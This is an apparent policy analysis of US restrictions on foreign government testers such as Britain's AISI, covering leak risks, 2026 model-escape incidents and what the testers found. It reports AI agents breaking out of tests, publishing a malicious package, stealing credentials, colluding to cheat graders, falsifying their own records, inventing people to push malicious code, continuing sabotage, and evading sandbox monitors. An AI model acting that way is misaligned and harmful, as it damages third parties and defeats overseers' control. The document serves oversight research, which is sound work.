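In July 2026, developers began to disclose that models under test had broken into real systems. This weakens the objection that a simulation is easier than a real network with people defending it. In one of the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python code. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers. One belonged to a security company, and the model stole that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

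The models did not need great skill for most of this. Anthropic reports that the models got in through weak passwords and pages that required no login, and found no complex vulnerabilities. OpenAI's models, however, exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out of their test environment. A foreign tester with early access therefore has a dangerous tool, especially since testers often work with the misuse filters switched off.

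But customers never get that unfiltered version, so the danger of giving AISI access to it doesn't end when the developer releases the model. If that access is too dangerous the day before the launch, it is nearly as dangerous the day after. The model's power is therefore a reason to secure the testing, but only a weak reason to postpone it until after the launch.

### The RUSI study of outside testers

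The most detailed work on leaks from testers is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, May 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It reports on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and draws on 39 experts in all, including evaluators, security specialists, officials and AI company staff. The study, which Google supported, covers private evaluators of closed models, not government testers, so it applies to AISI only by analogy.

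The experts named seven ways in which outside access can go wrong:

- someone steals a working copy of the model
- someone learns enough about its training to build a similar one
- someone tampers with the model itself
- someone finds a way past its safeguards
- an evaluator or developer exposes material by accident
- someone steals an evaluator's login
- an evaluator's access stays open after the work is finished

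One security failure can lead to another. An attacker who gets an evaluator's password may at first be able only to send prompts, then move through poorly separated systems until they can reach the weights. The attacker may end up copying the model or using it in a real attack.

Hurel and colleagues then rated each kind of access against each risk. They call a risk high when an attack would be much harder without that access. They rated the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous overall, because someone with it can remove safeguards or plant a hidden flaw that affects every later user. Reading the internals rated high for theft and accidental exposure. Sending prompts and seeing evaluation results rated lowest, but both still carry some risk. For example, prompts are enough for distillation.

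These ratings rest on expert judgement, and the paper acknowledges that few incidents have occurred. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of the real examples come from outside evaluation. The closest example is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta gave the model, including its weights, to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. That case shows the risk of handing out copies of a model, but AISI apparently does not receive copies.

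Hurel and colleagues conclude that security for outside access should be matched to each evaluation, and that a blanket restriction is unnecessary. They recommend that developers and evaluators agree on a common vocabulary for levels of access, set shared standards for granting and revoking it, and report incidents to each other so that the ratings can improve. They also recommend that evaluators ask only for what a test requires, and that developers make it hard to extract more. They want to keep security from hindering safety-critical testing, or in their words, "limiting the attack surface without limiting the evaluation surface". They warn that too little access can leave evaluators unable to find the risks they were hired to look for.

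Google had some reason to like that conclusion, since it needs outside evaluators to vouch for its models and also needs to keep its secrets. A study paid for by a company that wanted to keep testers out might have reached a different one. Still, the conclusion is modest, and because the study does not rate nationality, its ratings don't support treating a foreign evaluator as riskier than a domestic one.

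### The leak that did happen

The best-documented leak of access to a restricted model in 2026 began with a contractor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported in April that members of a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. One of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The group guessed where the model was hosted using knowledge of Anthropic's habits exposed in an earlier breach at Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI training services. Bloomberg found no sign that the group had used the model for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

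This supports the claim that each outside body adds risk, but it gives less support to a limit on foreign state testers, because AISI is one body and Washington's own arrangements gave access to many more. When the Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return in June, it allowed more than 100 companies and institutions to use it, so adding one foreign institute would have made the list about 1% longer.

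An official could answer that AISI differs from other holders. It tests with filters off and sees details of safeguards that a bank using the model never sees, and American agencies cannot inspect AISI's offices or prosecute its staff as easily as they could an American company's. These differences would justify asking AISI to meet a security standard before it receives the most sensitive material, but officials have not publicly said that it fell short of any such standard.

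### Where models broke out in 2026

If foreign testers were unusually careless, the incidents of 2026 should show it. The table lists the incidents that the developers and AISI have described in detail.

| Who ran the test | Models | What happened outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on its own systems, July | GPT-5.6 Sol, an unreleased research model and others | Broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
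| Irregular, a private contractor, in tests for Anthropic; four incidents, the earliest in January | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model | Broke into real organisations' systems; published the malicious package |
| Irregular, in tests of OpenAI's models | OpenAI models | Broke into a real website that shared a name with the fictional target |
| AISI, 25 to 28 July | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive real people |

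The largest incident happened inside OpenAI. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the models did. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of its models that work on their own over many steps, on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a flag as proof. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible.

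Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they all installed software from the same server, and one agent found that it could leave messages there by creating folders. About 1,200 agents joined in and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks.

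They wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their records and disqualify them, so they didn't use the trick and began to study the scorer instead. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. Some also learned to falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

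The investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They looked only at the weeks around the attack and did not examine the break-in to OpenAI's own systems. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also places the incident in the company's internal evaluations, so the point that matters for foreign access is not in doubt. No foreign tester was involved, and a rule requiring the US government to test first would not have prevented the incident.

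The Irregular cases came from a mistake in setting up the tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic found the first three cases by searching 141,006 test runs. By the end of July it had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic later found the January case in a set of records that its first search had missed. The same contractor built the tests in all four cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the supply chain for evaluations.

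Only AISI's case supports the argument for limits. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. The developers' filters were off, and AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could fetch tools. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst incident, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, invented several people to vouch for it, and pressed the project's volunteer maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Agents had been taking such actions for up to three days before AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic. The team then shut the tests down within an hour.

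AISI found no lasting harm, but it admits that in several cases only an alert person prevented harm. The code could have reached the project's American users. An official could fairly cite this incident as an example of a foreign tester endangering American systems, but it is not the reason given in reports of the September request to keep new models from AISI.

The example would also be weaker evidence than it seems. AISI says that open internet access and disabled filters were common practice in such tests. The harm was greater at OpenAI and Irregular, where models got into real systems, than at AISI, where the worst attempts failed. A few weeks later, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. The cause was weak containment, which turned up wherever people tested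 strong models, at home and abroad.

In response to the AISI and Irregular cases, OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it agrees on isolation, monitoring and internet access with outside testers, and said it wanted to preserve rigorous independent evaluation. Anthropic set new requirements for partners that run unreleased models without safeguards. Neither company announced that it would stop working with AISI, though both own the secrets at stake and would suffer most from a leak.

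### Time to repair systems at home

The main reason for the September request was the need to repair vulnerable systems, judging by the senior official's explanation in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. That need is real, because the organisations that the escaped models broke into had left simple security holes open, and a government that runs thousands of old systems will have many more. In Britain, two government pilot projects used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit, and officials are trying to fix them faster.

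The time US agencies need to repair their systems seems a weaker reason to make AISI, in London, wait to test a model. Attackers can use a model once the developer releases it widely or someone steals it, and AISI's testing does neither. If officials ask a developer to hold a launch for 30 days while agencies repair their systems, and AISI tests the model during those 30 days, the agencies get as much time as they would have without AISI's testing. Making AISI wait helps only if its access is itself a danger, so the argument about repair time depends on the argument that access could lead to leaks.

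The official's best reply is that a tester with a strong model can find vulnerabilities, and a list of unrepaired ones in widely used software is valuable to a spy. A foreign government that received a model on the same day as the US government might find a vulnerability in an American system before Americans did. This would justify limits between hostile countries, but allies run much of the same software, so they have reason to share the list quickly, since a vulnerability in a common router exposes them both.

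Thirty days may also be the wrong length. It is long enough to keep a tester from doing useful work before a launch, but probably too short for a government to repair much of its ageing software. If the US wants flaws in the models' own safeguards fixed before a launch, AISI's help would save time, as it did in 2025.

### What the delay costs an ally

Comments by British officials lend some support to Washington's case. Bloomberg reported that they played down the effect of the September request, and AISI's director told Parliament that the institute could still test the models that mattered most to the field. If missing one version of Mythos does so little harm, waiting a few weeks can hardly do serious harm.

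Those statements are weak evidence. A British minister who hoped to win access back had good reason not to complain in public, and ministers were lobbying for a reversal during those same weeks, which suggests that losing access did some harm. Britain also faces the same attackers as the United States and has its own vulnerabilities to fix, so by Washington's own reasoning early access is worth having.

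How much harm a delay does depends heavily on how a government imposes it. AISI could plan around a wait of five working days that applied to every model and ended on a known date. In September there was no published rule or end date, so testers could not plan around the delay.

Limits can also harm the country that imposes them by driving customers away. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary written after the June export controls, argues that such measures push other countries towards building their own models or using open ones, many of them Chinese. It cites a group of British companies, including the arms maker BAE Systems, that had just announced plans for a sovereign British frontier model. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, likewise called the June order an effective advertisement for alternatives to American AI. Companies announce sovereign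 projects for many reasons, and a plan may not produce a competitive model, but officials should still count lost customers when they assess a limit.

### Does a limit stop adversaries?

The June letter was based on the risk that foreign military intelligence services would get hold of Anthropic's models. That risk has some basis. By Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. RUSI's commentary cites the case to show how much depends on the tools that attackers build around a model.

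For limits on foreign testers, it matters more that the group used a commercially available model. Nobody has reported an adversary getting a frontier model through a state testing institute. A limit on AISI closes a route that adversaries are not known to have used, but they can still buy access to commercial models.

Limits on customers would cover that route, but they are hard to enforce for a model on a company's servers. R Street notes that users can hide their location with ordinary privacy software, and that nothing in the June order stopped an American from asking a question and forwarding the answer abroad. Export control officers can visit a warehouse and count machines, but they can't do the same for a hosted model. Identity checks would make evasion harder, but a determined intelligence service can find an American willing to open an account.

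Adversaries can also wait for open-weight models to catch up, since AISI estimates that the best ones are only four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. Tests of Kimi K3 fit that estimate. In July it averaged 17 steps, apparently in the same exercise that AISI had given Mythos Preview, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mythos Preview. The Next Web reported that Kimi K3 had matched or beaten Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, a result David Sacks called "concerning", but it was still far behind the strongest American models at hacking.

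Limits can be useful even though open models catch up quickly, contrary to what critics sometimes claim, because an attacker who is five months ahead of everyone else's defences can do a great deal. But the short lag caps what a limit can achieve, and a short delay in giving access achieves only part of that. Suppose open models will match a new model 150 days after its developer finishes it, and AISI needs 20 days for its tests. A spy who steals AISI's access halfway through the tests would be 140 days ahead of the open models. If AISI first had to wait 30 days, the spy would be 110 days ahead. The delay cuts the head start by about a fifth but doesn't make the theft less likely, as better security at AISI would.

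Someone who steals a model's weights keeps the copy for good and can study how the model works, which may also help them catch up with the next model sooner. Permanently refusing to send weights abroad therefore protects far more than delaying answers to prompts does.

### How far the argument reaches

The security case is strong for some kinds of material and very weak for others.

| Material | What an adversary gains if it leaks | What the argument supports |
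|---|---|---|
| Prompts to a hosted model with its safeguards on | A short preview of what customers will get | At most a brief delay |
| Prompts to a hosted model with its safeguards off | Use of an unfiltered model until the developer closes the account | Strict security at the tester; a delay only while a known hole is open |
| Weights | A permanent copy | Refusal in nearly all cases |
| Security details | A list of weak points, useful until someone repairs them | Sharing with a few named people under tight control |
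| Written safety findings | Usually nothing an attacker can use | Removing the dangerous passages and sending the rest |

Refusing to send weights does little harm to oversight, since testers can do most of their work remotely. Security details are the hardest case, because a tester who doesn't know how a filter works will miss some of its flaws, but a leaked description would help every attacker until the developer changed the filter.

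Limits are hardest to justify for written findings. Hurel and colleagues do rate evaluation results as a high risk for accidental exposure, though, because they can reveal known vulnerabilities. A report that contains a working exploit deserves protection, but a table of pass rates or an account of how a developer chose its tests does not. Neither the model's power nor the time needed for repairs is a reason to keep these from a European regulator. The security argument is strongest for attack code, but it doesn't support withholding a whole report because a few pages contain such code.

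The June order instead controlled ordinary use of Fable 5 but not reports about it, because officials were worried about one technique for getting past the model's safeguards.

### Motives other than security

Because the security case is uneven, critics have looked for other explanations. The most common is the dispute that led the government to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. R Street adds that President Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, and that the June letter arrived while the company was still fighting the designation in court. It also says the technique behind the letter worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government took no action against. A news report posted by Rep.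 Liccardo's office, which had joined the lawmakers demanding an explanation, said a week later that the government had not officially given one.

Officials reject this account and blame the company's conduct. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said Anthropic had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough, given what the government had expected before the launch. The official also claimed that Anthropic had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said the company had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Sacks said the administration had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic put its consumer product ahead of safety, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting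 with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. Fortune reported in June that Anthropic told officials that night that other available models could do the same thing, but they were not persuaded.

The sequence of events suggests that spite toward Anthropic wasn't the only reason for the limits. The government had helped test Fable 5 and, by one account, approved its release three days before the letter. Officials who only wanted to hurt Anthropic could have objected then. Two weeks after the letter, the White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 and, according to Axios, gave security as the reason. The September request covered both companies. The quarrel may well explain why officials trusted Anthropic so little in June and chose such a blunt measure, but it can't explain why the policy also covered OpenAI, the company's main rival.

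The evidence for industrial protection as a motive is weaker. Kelly notes that the "wider protectionist shift" that worried British officials in September was among American technology companies, not in the government. The senior official's remark that the White House wanted to go first "because they're American companies" seems to be more about ownership than security, but one phrase from an anonymous source is weak evidence.

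Limits on foreign access also reduce American companies' sales, which a protectionist would want to avoid. Sacks made that complaint within weeks of defending the June controls, warning that restricting access to American models went against the president's plan to win the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). American companies that get a strong model first do benefit, because they can repair their systems before foreign competitors can. A developer also benefits if it becomes a trusted supplier to the government, as RUSI's commentary points out. These gains could make companies and officials slower to object to a limit, but there is no sign that they caused one.

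It is harder to rule out that Washington wanted a bargaining advantage. Britain regained access after its AI minister lobbied Washington, and lobbying would have had little purpose if the wait had depended only on American agencies finishing their tests. But the talks may simply have reassured officials about AISI's security, and no one has reported that Washington asked for anything in return. If the White House published the start and end dates of each review, outsiders could check whether foreign testers got access when testing finished or when negotiations did.

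## What the limits do to oversight in other countries

When a home government keeps a model from foreign testers, other countries lose whatever those testers would have found. The best evidence of how much they lose comes from AISI, which publishes much of its work. It studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and some of its results have changed products or led to official warnings.

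### What AISI's tests have found

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, AISI's testers found several ways to make the model answer requests it should refuse. OpenAI's separate monitor, which checks the model's answers, caught the output of all but one of these attacks. The remaining attack got past every layer of protection, and OpenAI was still fixing the flaw when it published its report on the model at launch. OpenAI pointed out that a real attacker would have set off many warnings and eventually lost the account. AISI's testers had seen the design of the safeguards and did not risk a ban, so they could find a flaw that an outsider might have needed much longer to find.

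People who defend computer networks learn more from AISI's hacking tests. In April 2026, Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network in three of ten attempts. A later version of the same model succeeded in six of ten. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system that the April version had failed to finish, in three of ten attempts. Anthropic had given this stronger version to its partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A government that relied on the April result would have underestimated the model those partners were using.

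AISI also estimates how fast this ability is growing, based on the longest hacking tasks that models complete on their own 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI could not say whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

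The simulated networks in these tests had no defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside. The results may also understate the model's abilities, because its performance was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on how much text it could process per attempt.

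AISI then built a better-defended network called Zero Energy, with protective software on its machines and no deliberately planted entry point. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The developers' safeguards were off, no human security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. When AISI published the results in December, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, Help Net Security reports. He also warned them not to take the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

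OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol widely in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. If AISI had tested only the earlier model, it would have reported that the network was not breached.

### Whether people can supervise the models

AISI also tests whether models work against the people using them. In April 2026 it gave several models AI safety research tasks in which sabotage had already begun and measured how often they continued it. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI urged caution about these figures because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and the tests covered only some kinds of bad behaviour.

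Since models sometimes misbehave, companies use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released with them in June, included a section of AISI's findings on how well people could monitor the model. Anthropic itself found that Mythos 5's written reasoning was denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

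AISI has tracked this question across models in its pre-release tests. Its December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning cannot catch thinking that the model doesn't write down. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed only six-minute problems.

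They also told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, according to 凤凰网. The figure for earlier models was below 15%. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

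Google and OpenAI have also reported similar declines in their own newest models. AISI can add a comparison because it ran the same tests on unreleased models from rival companies, which cannot test each other's models before release.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on any single test result. Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs in one of AISI's tests, so its behaviour there may be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Testers are also struggling to keep up with new releases and pay for computing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Losing access does less harm when the tests are weak, though these problems affect American testers as much as British ones.

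### What Britain missed over Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations without showing it to AISI. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, had behaved worst of the models in AISI's July hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations. This raised the obvious question of whether Mythos 5.1 would do the same.

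AISI was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on that question at about the same time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which an AI model simulated the whole environment, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did could reach a real person. With its hacking filters off, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI could have run the same simulation on Mythos 5.1 in the weeks before its release.

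Anthropic also wrote that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what it put in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. It called this "weak evidence" that people might find the model harder to monitor. In June, readers could compare AISI's findings on monitoring Mythos 5 with Anthropic's, but AISI had no such findings to offer for Mythos 5.1.

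The December results make this gap look more serious, because the next model, Mythos 5.2, escaped AISI's monitor three times as often as any earlier model tested. AISI might have seen the change coming in August if it had tested Mythos 5.1. This is an inference, since the change may have first appeared in Mythos 5.2, and nobody has published a flaw in Mythos 5.1 that AISI would have caught.

AISI could not have done all its usual work on the model anyway. After the July incident, it paused its riskiest hacking tests while it restricted internet access, set up live monitoring and redesigned some of its evaluations. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work. So Britain lost its chance to examine Mythos 5.1's safeguards, its behaviour in simulations and how easily people could monitor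 it, but AISI probably could not have run a full hacking test.

### Testing before and after release

A developer can fix many flaws after a model goes on sale if the model runs on the developer's own servers, as OpenAI did with the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. Late testing still matters because attackers may find a flaw before the testers do. Suppose AISI needs 20 working days to find a hole in a model's filters. If it starts 20 working days before launch, the developer can close the hole before customers can use the model, but if it starts on launch day, attackers have about four weeks to find the hole first.

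When a model is tested only after release, attackers may not find a flaw before the testers do, and the company may ban those who come close. The delay does more harm when the flaw needs a large repair, such as Anthropic's restructuring of its safeguards in 2025, because a company that already has millions of customers is less free to make one or to postpone the product. If the model's weights can be downloaded, testing after release comes too late to protect anyone, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

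But testing before release does not find everything. AISI had tested Mythos 5's behaviour before June, and Anthropic published the findings with the model. The attacks on real people came to light only in late July, nearly seven weeks after the release. AISI then used what it had learned from the attacks when it tested GPT-6 Astra before release. If a home government makes foreign testers wait until release, they can therefore still do useful work, but their findings will mostly help with the next model.

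### Working without early access

Foreign authorities can rely on American findings if the US government shares them, but CAISI's reported halt on publishing its assessments made that harder. A foreign government would also have to trust that the American tests covered the issues it cares about. For example, a European regulator might want to know how a model handles requests in Polish, while the US framework concentrates on national security.

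CAISI's work on the Chinese company DeepSeek shows why other countries may want their own testers. In September 2025 the centre compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. It downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran the models on its own servers, so it needed nobody's permission. When CAISI used a common trick to bypass safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work.

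Those are large differences, and other laboratories could check them by downloading the same weights. But CAISI's mission includes promoting American AI, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Governments such as France's or Indonesia's have good reason to use CAISI's measurements but to be wary of how Washington presents them. They could not repeat the tests on a closed American model without the developer's help.

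Anyone can also test the version that ordinary customers use. This shows what the public can do with a model today, but it can badly understate the model's capabilities. When Fable 5's filters detect a hacking request, they pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Anthropic reports in its system card that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking, while Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, scores far higher on tasks such as writing exploits. A tester in London with an ordinary Fable 5 account would have measured mostly Opus 4.8 and learned little about what someone could do after getting past the filters.

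Private companies sometimes publish tests of restricted models. The Decoder reports that XBOW, a security company, had ten experts try Mythos Preview and found that it missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6. The result is useful to people choosing a tool for finding flaws in their software. But XBOW needed Anthropic's permission to test the model, so a government limit could stop such tests too.

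Open-weight models are the only strong ones that a foreign tester can study in full without asking permission. They are good for practice, and testing them shows what attackers can already download. They are also a rough guide to closed models. AISI estimates that the best open models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. But a model that always succeeded at Zero Energy came only two months after one that always failed. A government that could test only open models might learn about such a jump half a year after it happened.

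### How governments reacted

British officials were more alarmed in private than their public statements suggested. In August 2026, before Anthropic left AISI out, the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models. In September a government source told the newspaper that national security officials feared AISI would no longer receive the most advanced models, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary from Azerbaijan. Some officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at Washington's request, though they had no confirmation. Officials also worried about the economic harm if British companies fell behind in access to the best models.

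These are second-hand reports of anonymous remarks, but they fit the British government's lobbying in Washington. Ministers avoided criticism in public, and in October Narayan spoke of a long-standing relationship with the US built on trust, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and called on governments to make independent testing mandatory. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes him and Preston Byrne, an American lawyer who blamed Britain's difficulties on its regulation of online speech.

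A British testing law would help when a developer simply did not want to cooperate. It would help less against a limit imposed by the US government, because the developer would then face conflicting demands from two governments, as it may in the EU. The law might not have covered Mythos 5.1, since Anthropic had released that model only to American organisations and a British law would most naturally apply to models on sale in Britain.

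In response to the June 2026 export controls, the European Commission said that security was a shared concern and that measures should not discriminate against partners. The controls affected European oversight by delaying ENISA's access to Mythos, though nobody outside the talks can say by how long.

It is harder to know how far American limits have pushed Europe towards building its own AI. European politicians wanted this long before the limits. In February 2025, more than a year before the June letter, the Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. The limits gave supporters of that policy a new argument. It is too early to know whether they will lead to a European model good enough to replace the American ones.

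In May 2026 Britain's AISI also agreed to share research findings and testing methods with Australia's AI Safety Institute, and on 30 June Britain and Germany published a joint statement on AI safety. Lutnick withdrew the export controls the same day, but officials must have begun work on the statement earlier, so the timing is little evidence of their reasons. Britain took over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in December, and plans to seek shared principles on AI through it. The G20 includes both the US and China, so it could in theory discuss limits imposed by either.

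### The international network of state testers

State testers also cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Ten members, including the US, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

The network has mostly worked on methods. Laboratories often get different scores from the same model because they word the questions differently or allow it different numbers of attempts. Members therefore run the same tests and compare results. Their first exercise used Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with downloadable weights. In an exercise published in July 2025, they tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks. They met again in Seoul in 2026 to agree on further good practice.

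This work helps small institutes that have no access to unreleased models, because they can run tests that others have already checked. It also makes one country's findings more useful in another. But membership does not entitle an institute to see anything, so each member still has to get closed models from the developers, and the network cannot overrule a home government that objects.

The most ambitious joint work on closed models has involved only Britain and the US. They agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share access to them, and that autumn they jointly evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Both governments had the models at the same time, which shows that American review does not have to come before British review.

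### The case that foreign oversight lost little

Review by a developer's home government may make a model safer for people abroad. American agencies can use classified knowledge of hacking methods, and they can have a model for up to 30 days, far longer than AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If they find a flaw and the developer fixes it, a customer in London also benefits, because the same filters usually protect everyone, as Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 did in July.

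The American agencies could provide all of these benefits while AISI tested alongside them. Making AISI wait would improve scrutiny only if the agencies shared their findings, so that it could concentrate on what they had missed. No official has described such an arrangement. A foreign regulator that cannot see the results has to take Washington's word for them. The United States refused to rely on China's word in the same way when it insisted on sending its own inspectors to Chinese audit firms.

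Defenders of the limits can also point out that AISI's access was always at the companies' discretion. If Anthropic left AISI out of Mythos 5.1 for its own reasons, no government limit caused the lack of British findings on the model. That argument does not apply to the September request, which held back developers that had been willing to share. AISI can persuade a developer by offering free, expert testing, but it has much less to offer the White House.

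The interruption in Britain was also short. It was public for 17 days, whereas AISI's own pause in its riskiest hacking tests lasted about eight weeks. But companies now release models so quickly that several can come out during a short interruption. In September OpenAI and Anthropic released five models between them, and AISI is known to have tested only one, GPT-6 Astra, before its release.

The fear that AISI would stop receiving the most advanced models has so far proved wrong. The Next Web suggested in September that Anthropic's next launch would show whether the company had made a one-off decision or adopted a policy. The September releases looked bad for Britain by that standard, but AISI had Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. Testers in Japan, Australia and the EU are not known to have received it early.

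## Ways to let foreign inspectors in without giving secrets away

Inspectors who check nuclear plants and chemical factories often have to work around secrets they don't need to see. Treaty negotiators dealt with this through managed access, in which the host lets an inspector confirm a particular fact but hides unrelated secrets. For example, an inspector can swab a workshop wall and test for traces to find out whether someone has handled enriched uranium there. She doesn't need to read the drawings on the workbench, so the host can cover them.

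Managed access suits AI testing when the tester's question has a short answer, such as whether a model can take over a simulated company network without help. It is much less suitable for questions about how a developer's misuse filters work, because the tester needs to check the secret information itself.

### Nuclear and chemical inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. In 1997 it approved a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places than older agreements did. *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the text. The agency normally gives 24 hours' written notice, with reasons, and the country's officials may accompany the inspectors as long as they don't delay them. A country can ask for arrangements, called managed access, that protect commercial secrets or information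 that would help others build a bomb. These arrangements must still let the agency credibly establish that the place holds no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

If inspectors find an inconsistency, the agency must hear the country's explanation before drawing a conclusion. Disputes can be slow because, under the older agreements, a disagreement over extra access can go to the agency's board and then to arbitration, though the board can demand urgent action in the meantime.

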